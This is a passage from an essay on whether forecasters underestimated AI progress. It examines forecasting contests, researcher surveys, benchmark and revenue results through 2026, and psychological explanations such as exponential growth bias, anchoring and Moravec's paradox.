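The gains carried over to new photographs, so skeptics were largely wrong to suspect that researchers had merely tuned their networks to the test images. Their doubt that networks could name objects in unfamiliar settings was well founded in 2019 but no longer applies to the best models. Evidence could settle both doubts because the skeptics had asked for something that others could measure.

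The skeptics were right that "human-level" on ImageNet did not mean human-level recognition. By 2015 networks had matched a person at labeling the kind of photographs people post on Flickr, but they were much worse than people at recognizing a chair lying on its side. Adversarial examples, which have been a problem for more than a decade, remain the clearest sign that networks and people see differently.

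The remaining doubts are mostly about whether machines can count, follow lines and judge where things are. These abilities were never part of image classification, which only requires naming the object, so the doubts differ from the AI effect, the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it.

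## Whether experts have underestimated AI progress in general

Andrej Karpathy's 2011 forecast for CIFAR-10 turned out much too low, but it was only one forecast about one task, image classification. To find out whether experts usually underestimate AI, we need many forecasts on many tasks, including the unremarkable forecasts that came true.

Researchers often say that AI progress surprised them, but this is weak evidence that experts underestimated it in general. People who were surprised by a result are more likely to mention it than people who expected it. Their accounts also don't show how far off they were, since someone who thought a task was ten years away and someone who thought it was impossible may both say they were astonished. Both may also misremember what they used to think.

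A forecast written down in advance has a number and a date, so others can check it. The most useful ones also include probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a benchmark score a median of 60% and a 95th percentile of 75%. This means the forecaster thinks the score is as likely to be above 60% as below it, and has a 1 in 20 chance of being above 75%. If the result is 80%, the forecaster may just have been unlucky. But if results come in above the 95th percentile on question after question, the forecaster expects too little progress.

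### MATH, MMLU and the olympiad

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any program would have on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The MATH benchmark consists of problems from contests for strong high school students, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Something Something v2 tests whether a program recognizes actions in short videos. The fourth benchmark measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures under adversarial attack.

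| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best scores at the start were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any program would score above 20% on MATH. They expected robustness to improve faster than it did, so they were not pessimistic about AI in general, and their big mistakes were about language models.

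Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which made some of the misses look worse. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, later thought that the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, to forecast the best MATH score for 2026 with no limit on the range. The team gave about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50% by then, and it passed 50% in 2022.

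The forecast of 12.7% was too low partly because of unlucky timing. Google released the model that scored 50.3% on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. The best score until then was about 7%, so the forecast would have been too high if Google had waited one more day.

Steinhardt had thought the crowd was too optimistic in expecting more than 50% accuracy on MATH by 2025. The team that built the benchmark had written that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would require better algorithms. Steinhardt believes that most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did, but this is only his impression, because they recorded no forecasts.

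In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in a subject such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people who had ranked at the top of past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

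| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results all came from the same improvement in language models, so it makes more sense to treat them as one surprise than as four. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 on the specialists' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Google published around the time of that round.

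Although the participants underestimated progress in AI, they overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI specialists may therefore have done better partly because people tend to be enthusiastic about their own field.

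Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The rule works less well when a new method arrives. For example, a straight line through the ImageNet results of 2010 and 2011 underestimated the improvement in 2012 by more than eight percentage points.

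### What researchers expected of mathematics

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Surveys this large are the best available record of the expectations of ordinary AI researchers, as opposed to people who enjoy forecasting.

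Planned Obsolescence judged the 2016 group's forecasts to be reasonably well calibrated, though progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. The forecasts in the 2022 survey, which took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, were worse. Respondents thought it would take years before AI could write an essay for a high school history class, but it took months.

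Many respondents then gave earlier dates. In 2022 the survey's median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues a year later, reported a median of 2047. But VentureBeat reports that the 2023 group still expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one.

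In the December 2024 survey, the median forecast for solving such a problem moved further away, to about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That was 30 years ahead, compared with 27 in the previous survey. The two surveys had different respondents, so the shift may mean little, but the researchers clearly did not expect what happened next.

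In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI systems' answers to ten research problems. Four systems together got passing grades on seven of them, Johnson (2026) reported in the Washington Post. That summer, an article in The Decoder still described the six remaining Millennium problems as being as far out of reach for AI as for people. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone in the history of mathematics. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November.

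The researchers had expected the first such solution to take 30 years, and it took less than two. According to OpenAI's paper, mathematicians and AI models produced its proof together, and the Riemann proof was joint work too. Someone who counts only unaided solutions could therefore dispute the exact date, but with 28 years of the forecast period left, this does little to defend the forecast. The 30-year figure is also a median, not a certainty, and some respondents will have given a solution by 2026 a small chance.

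Hardly anyone else made much better predictions. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He notes that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was an exception. In July 2025, Schmidt predicted that AI would soon transform mathematics, a prediction Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

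### A panel that knew about the earlier misses

By 2025 the failed forecasts for MATH and MMLU were well known, so forecasters could correct for them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

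In the first surveys, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median member of the public expected 50%. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so AI passed the experts' forecast more than four years early.

The experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Some of those with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution within 15 years is about 45%. But that rate comes from a period when AI could not contribute, so it was a poor guide to progress with AI's help.

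Experts also underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The error was smaller than it sounds, since the test used only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out. A score of 14% means about two correct solutions, and 33% means five. When the panel made its forecast, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts expected models to solve only about three more problems by the end of 2030 than by the end of 2026.

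The panel's 2026 forecasts for longer programming tasks did not hold up much better. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It calls this the model's "time horizon". When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a model from Anthropic with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

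The same survey asked when the time horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Superforecasters had expected less of AI than the specialists in the 2022 tournament, so the order had reversed, at least on this question. Over nine months, the superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. They may have learned from several years of poor forecasting scores.

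Forecasting is itself a task on which AI caught up quickly. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

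### Forecasts that came close

Some forecasts from the same period were good, though accounts of how AI took everyone by surprise rarely mention them. In July 2022, right after the first Hypermind results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. When that month came, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast (41st percentile), and the best score on MMLU was 86.4%, slightly above his median (66th percentile). The crowd forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were about as accurate.

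Steinhardt had listed ways scores might rise, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he forgot that new models would also train on more data. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU scores for the second year running. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had said publicly that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. Two good forecasts by one person are limited evidence, but they show that progress could still be predicted the year after the leap of 2022.

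The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a larger test. Between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, it surveyed 421 people about their predictions for the end of 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
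| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, contest tasks in computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
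| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 72%. Anyone who answered after that had much less of the year's progress left to predict. Even so, the median respondent avoided the large error on FrontierMath that someone expecting progress to level off would have made.

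Half of these people thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist by 2030, whereas the median date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers was 2047. But within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better on the year's questions than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions was likewise almost unrelated to their views on the long-term risks.

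Some forecasts also overestimated progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress that ends with superintelligence. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. The group graded its own work, but it published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. Todd, who could draw on most of 2026, puts the overall pace at 70–90% and considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts.

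### Sixty years of optimists

Many early expert forecasts of AI progress were too optimistic, though those made since 2021 have tended to be too cautious. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Nothing like that had happened by 1985, or even by 2005.

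In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 published statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whether it was made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of amateurs. AI Impacts later found that this comparison came from a misread spreadsheet column, and the two authors agreed. The finding about 15 to 25 years does not depend on that column.

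Published predictions of when human-level AI will arrive are bound to lean toward optimism, because someone who thinks it is 200 years away, or that the question is silly, has little reason to publish a date. The neural network doubters described earlier rarely gave one.

Self-driving cars are the best-known recent case of experts and companies overestimating AI progress. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. In 2019 Musk expected more than a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. Driverless taxis do now operate, but the median LEAP expert expects autonomous vehicles to provide only 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030.

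*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, grades twelve of what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five. It judged one correct, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad in 2025. The four it judged wrong all overestimated progress. They were Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists, and the predictions that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

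One out of five is a poor record, but the site chose attention-grabbing predictions, and people who want attention tend to predict that something will happen soon. The site also scores a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. He writes that reading their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have given pretty good results. The two findings are compatible, because a forecast can miss its deadline and still be closer to the truth than one that puts the same event decades away.

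### Scores, revenue and weddings

One popular explanation of this mixed record is that forecasters underestimate how well AI will score on tests and overestimate how much it will affect the world. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the slower rate pessimists predict.

Some forecasts that Cotra made in January 2026 fit this well. In each of five areas, she named one task she gave AI an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and one she gave a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scores them as of August 13. Several AI systems had got full marks at the mathematics olympiad, including on its hardest problem. In May Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* after months of play, and in June a newer model finished a remake of it in about 50 hours. But nobody had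 clearly shown that AI could organize a birthday party for 20 guests, one of the 80% tasks, and a wedding for 100 was still far off.

Cotra estimates that the milestones overall were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She left much of the scoring to two AI models, whose scores sometimes differed, and several of the verdicts are judgment calls. But the contrast between the olympiad and the wedding doesn't depend on those verdicts. A mathematics problem is fully stated and has a definite answer, while organizing a wedding involves unresponsive caterers and conflicts between relatives, and one serious mistake spoils the event.

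Other evidence supports the explanation. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced developers took longer when they could use the AI programming tools of early 2025. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated how worried the public would become.

Revenue is an exception, because forecasters underestimated it. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey were low by almost half, although they expected more from AI than nearly anyone else. This was partly because the survey gave them an old figure of $4.7 billion for the companies' combined annualized revenue, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true figure would have given a forecast of $19 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. A year later, superforecasters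 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, predicting $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

Forecasters also underestimated a practical danger. The AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give a beginner real help in making such weapons. However, the rating is OpenAI's judgment of its own model, not a measurement.

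A better dividing line is how much has to change outside the model. People can pay for a chatbot the day it improves, so revenue can rise about as fast as ability. Hospitals, roads and weddings have rules and habits, failures there can be serious, and progress depends on many people besides the model's developers. This distinction also fits earlier forecasting errors. Simon's forecast for 1985 covered all work, including physical work, and AI Impacts' 2016 respondents were also too optimistic about robots. It does less to explain why Simon's theorem took so long, since that error came purely from underestimating how hard the problem was.

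### Who answered, and what they were asked

Survey results also depend on who takes part. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. People from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2040 for human-level AI, while the most cited AI researchers gave 2050. The AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and X account, so it attracted people who already followed AI progress closely. They did well in a year of fast progress, but a similar group in 1965 would have included many people who agreed with Simon, whose forecast was too optimistic.

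*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract those who are unusually optimistic about the field. This bias cannot explain the surveys' low forecasts, because it would mean that AI researchers as a whole expected even slower progress and would have given a later date than 2054. The review also points out that the wording of questions strongly affects the answers.

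LEAP has had trouble with wording too. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked which would best match events. Critics objected that even in the "slow" scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher. No scenario had less progress than that. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" covered anything slower as well. That is logically fair, but calling so much progress "slow" may still have led people to forecast more of it.

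The critics also found a plain mistake. LEAP had asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but it reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance that rapid progress would happen. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23%, if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. The researchers accepted the criticism and changed their report. The mistake doesn't affect the benchmark forecasts, because anyone can look up a benchmark score.

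However, checkable questions have their own bias toward tasks on which AI improves quickly. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that AI nearly always fails, since a test that programs already pass isn't useful. A score that starts at 2% can rise much further than it can fall. Companies then work on the tasks that benchmarks measure, because customers and rivals see the scores. Cotra admits that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. A contest with more questions about planning weddings, repairing pipes or running a school would probably have produced fewer forecasts that turned out too low.

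The misses still count, because the forecasters knew which benchmarks they were predicting and could have allowed for all of this. But it does make a count of benchmark misses weak evidence of how experts would do on other questions. CIFAR-10 under adversarial attack is a useful check, because Steinhardt included it in the same contest as MATH and the forecasters were too optimistic about progress on it.

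The contests also cover a short and unusual period. Nearly all of them began after 2020, and the rise of large language models and the jump in their reasoning since 2024 account for most of the low forecasts. Todd says his early forecasts were too low mainly because he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he chose numbers about halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given what he knew, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

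Todd's scoring has similar limits. He looked at 18 months of rapid progress, took many of his measures from surveys he had taken part in, and had already argued publicly for short timelines. But he reports his misses as well as his successes. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were far too low. His ranking also agrees with the independent results. Over that period, superforecasters and the public expected the least progress, AI experts expected somewhat more, and company leaders expected slightly too much. "Almost everyone underestimated it" fairly describes forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue in 2025 and 2026, especially its abilities in mathematics. It does not describe the 2016 forecasts about self-driving cars and radiology, or almost any of Simon's predictions.

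How well people remember these wrong forecasts depends a good deal on who made them. Skeptics have quoted Simon and Hinton for years because both were famous, gave deadlines, and made predictions short enough to quote in a sentence. The median forecast of 2054 was worse than Hinton's, but it combined the answers of more than a thousand researchers, so no individual is blamed for it. The doubters of the 1990s and 2000s are even harder to evaluate because, except for Karpathy, hardly any of them wrote down how well they expected a program to name the objects in a photograph, or by when.

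## Psychological explanations: misjudging growth and difficulty

The superforecasters and paid contestants who underestimated AI in the early 2020s had good reason to be accurate. But people can misjudge how fast something grows or how hard a task is even when they have no stake in the outcome. Psychologists have studied some of these errors for fifty years, mostly by testing students and members of the public on subjects such as savings and pollution, so it isn't obvious how much the errors explain why people underestimated deep learning.

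### Doubling, and what people make of it

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. Suppose computing power doubles every year, growing from 1 unit to 2 in the first year. Someone guessing intuitively would add 1 more unit each year after that.

| Years | Doubling every year | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
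| 5 | 32 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

After two years the guess is off by only a quarter. After ten it is too low by a factor of 93.

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the first experiments on how people estimate exponential growth. They showed participants the start of a growing series and asked them to estimate a later value without formal calculation. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, gives one such series: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1971 to 1975. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value for 1980 should be 22,026. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants in the 1975 study estimated less than half the correct value, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth.

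A simple formula described the answers well. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it as if the factor were

α × e^(βb)

Here α is usually close to 1, and β measures how much of the growth a person takes into account, with 1 meaning all of it. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the series above, b is 1, so with α at 1 and β at 0.20, the yearly factor falls from 2.72 to 1.22, and the guess for 1980 is about 400. For computing power that doubles every year, the same values give growth of 15% a year, or a fourfold increase in ten years, which is an even worse estimate than the straight line gives. Seeing more of the series didn't help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

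Inverting the series, so that it fell instead of rising, did help. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 Utrecht students falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, for which the correct value five years later is 3. The best quarter of the students got such problems about right, and the median student's β rose to about 0.6. For this example, the formula puts the median student's guess near 10, about three or four times the right answer, while the typical guess for the rising series was too low by a factor of about 55. A falling series can't go below zero, and it has already covered most of the distance to zero by the time people have to guess. Someone who follows the falling price of a calculation should therefore misjudge progress in computing less than someone who follows the rising number of calculations a dollar buys.

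### Savers, calculators and experts

Later, in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, McKenzie and Liersch asked 99 students in California how much regular savings would be worth after 10 to 40 years. On average across 16 questions, 90% of the students guessed too low. Half of them were given calculators and told to use them, but did no better. For $400 a month at 10% interest over 40 years, most of them added up the deposits and then added 10% once, which gives $211,200. The right answer is about $2.4 million. Their arithmetic was correct, but they misunderstood how interest compounds. Every student who used a calculator or scratch paper thought it had made their answers more accurate.

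The bias seems to cost people money. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) found that American households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. They measured it using old surveys that asked people to estimate the total cost of repaying $1,000 in 12 monthly installments, and then the interest rate this implied. Someone who says $1,200 might answer 20%, but the true rate is 35%, because the debt shrinks with each payment and the borrower owes only about half of the $1,000 on average. As many as 98% gave too low a rate. McKenzie and Liersch objected that forgetting the shrinking debt is a different mistake from overlooking compound growth. They seem right, so the 98% figure does not measure exponential growth bias alone.

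Experts misjudge growth less, at least on familiar problems. McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019), in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions*, gave 39 academics at an economics and psychology conference 30 seconds to work out what €1,000 becomes after 30 years at 5%. The answer is €4,322. Their median guess was €4,500, though a quarter of them were more than 40% too low. Among 77 members of the public, the median guess for 40 years of regular saving was 34% of the right figure. Teaching people a shortcut also helps. Dividing 72 by the interest rate gives the approximate number of years it takes for money to double, so money at 5% doubles about every 14 years. But even trained professionals underestimated steep growth when the problem did not use numbers.

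Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends on scatterplots. People continued straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones. They did better if they knew more mathematics, or if the graph had a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height. AI researchers know plenty of mathematics and often use logarithmic scales, so they ought to be less prone to the bias than the people in most of these experiments.

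### Does the bias explain the doubts about AI?

Misjudging the exponential growth of computing explains little about the surprise of 2012. It could mislead only people who believed that more computing would make networks recognize objects, and most of the doubters did not believe this. Even a skeptic who understood exponential growth perfectly could have underestimated the increase in scale. The network that won in 2012 had about 6,000 times as many weights as LeCun's digit network of 1989 and learned from about 165 times as many images. Multiplying the two gives a crude measure of scale, which grew roughly a million-fold, doubling every 14 months for 23 years. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gives an increase of only about 2,900-fold over the same period. Much of the rest came from things the law does not cover, such as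 graphics cards.

The bias looks more relevant to recent forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be "another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". It estimates that AI capabilities double every seven months, which is about the same as METR's long-run doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete.

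That figure allows a rough check on the LEAP panel's forecast. In April 2026 the record time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Steady doubling every seven months gives almost exactly 3.4 hours. Extending the previous seven months' gain in a straight line would have given about 2.4 hours. So the typical expert accounted for exponential growth correctly and was wrong because progress sped up. Todd had expected 6 hours, which still looked about right in October.

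The longer forecast is harder to explain. The median expert predicted that the record would reach eight hours in 2030. At the same rate of doubling, it would get there in September 2027, and even a straight line through the experts' own figures for 2026 reaches eight hours in the second half of 2028. These experts must have expected progress to slow down, which is different from failing to grasp compound growth. That expectation is often sensible, because most exponential growth eventually levels off.

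### Starting from today's score

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in reverse order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for only the first few steps, which come to 24 in the first order and 1,680 in the second, and they adjusted too little from those partial results.

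A forecaster who looks up the best current score and adds a little may be doing the same. Karpathy's 2011 guess in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* fits this pattern because it was only 5 to 10 points above the best score at the time. But he also thought the training set was too small, and that alone could have led him to the same guess.

Anchoring is hard to prove from forecasts like this, because today's score is good evidence about tomorrow's. A proper test would give two groups of forecasters different starting figures. The AI Digest's survey accidentally came close to this when it gave people an outdated figure for AI companies' revenue. But it had no second group with the correct figure, so we can't tell how much the outdated one lowered the forecasts.

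### From 2% to 4%

Percentage scores on a test are also easy to misread. Todd blames some of his low forecasts on treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, not fully appreciating that it can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. In 2025 he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, a score AI passed a year early.

The reason lies in how problems differ in difficulty. Many tests have a few easy problems, a few extremely hard ones and a large number in between. A model that gets steadily better solves only a few more at first, then a great many, and then only a few more again because few are left. A common way to describe this is the logistic curve,

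score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x stands for ability. On this curve, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of solving a problem by the same amount. A score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. Doubling them gives 4 to 98, or about 4%. The same gain takes a program from 10% to 18%, which is close to Todd's figure, and from 80% to 89%.

| Doublings of the odds | Score on the logistic curve | Straight-line reading |
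|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% |
| 6 | 57% | 14% |
| 8 | 84% | 18% |
| 10 | 95% | 22% |

If a score starts at 2% and its odds double at each step, it reaches about 4% after one step and 95% after ten. Someone who saw only the first step and kept adding two points would expect 22% after ten. The best score on FrontierMath has followed such a curve fairly well. It rose from 2% in late 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025, about five doublings of the odds in 13 months, and then to 94% by September 2026, another four and a half doublings in about nine months.

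People may also dismiss low scores altogether. Lewis (2022), in the social science digest *Pro and Con*, describes 14 experiments by the psychologist Ed O'Brien with more than 10,000 participants. People tended to dismiss improvements in someone or something with a problem as "all the same" if they fell short of complete reform. O'Brien did not ask about AI, but a reader who treats scores of 2% and 4% on a mathematics test as the same failure would be making a similar mistake.

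The logistic curve would not have helped with the ImageNet challenge, though. Extending the odds of error from the rounded 2010 and 2011 error rates, 28% and 26%, gives an error rate of about 16% for 2017. A straight line gives 14%, which is slightly closer to the actual 2.3%. Neither calculation allows for a change of method like the one in 2012. Low scores are also noisy. On the 15 hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, solving two instead of one doubles the score, and that could just be luck.

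### What feels easy

People also judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it feels to them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined perception over hundreds of millions of years, so it now works without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

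Malik's point that people do not notice their own seeing helps explain why they misjudge how hard vision is. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that a very large part of the cerebral cortex handles vision, which shows the difficulty of the task. People also forget how long they took to learn to see. Malik said a 16-year-old needs only a short course to learn to drive because teenagers are already "visual geniuses" who know how objects look from different sides and what happens when one hides another. They learned most of this by the age of two.

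Some experimental evidence suggests that people use themselves as a model for AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) had people make choices, such as how to divide money, and then predict what an AI system would choose. Their predictions leaned toward their own choices. The experiment covered predictions about an AI's preferences, but not about which tasks would be hard for it.

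Introspection explains the optimism of 1966 better than the pessimism of 2010. It makes vision seem too easy, which could explain why a group at MIT planned to have a computer naming tools and cups by the end of a summer. By 2010 vision researchers had known for decades that the problem was hard, but they wrongly expected it to stay hard. Introspection also doesn't explain all of the early optimism. Malik himself said that in the early days people underestimated the difficulty of every part of AI, and Simon predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, a task that everyone finds difficult.

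Moravec's paradox made most sense when programmers had to write down the rules. Nobody can say exactly how they recognize a cat, so nobody could write a good program to do it. A network that learns from examples doesn't need the rules, only many labeled photographs, and by 2010 the web had a large supply of cat photographs. The effort a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to whether it will be easy or hard for a network. The best models of 2026 prove famous theorems and still sometimes miscount coffee mugs, much as Moravec would have expected, but they easily name the objects in a photograph.

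### The list under the photograph

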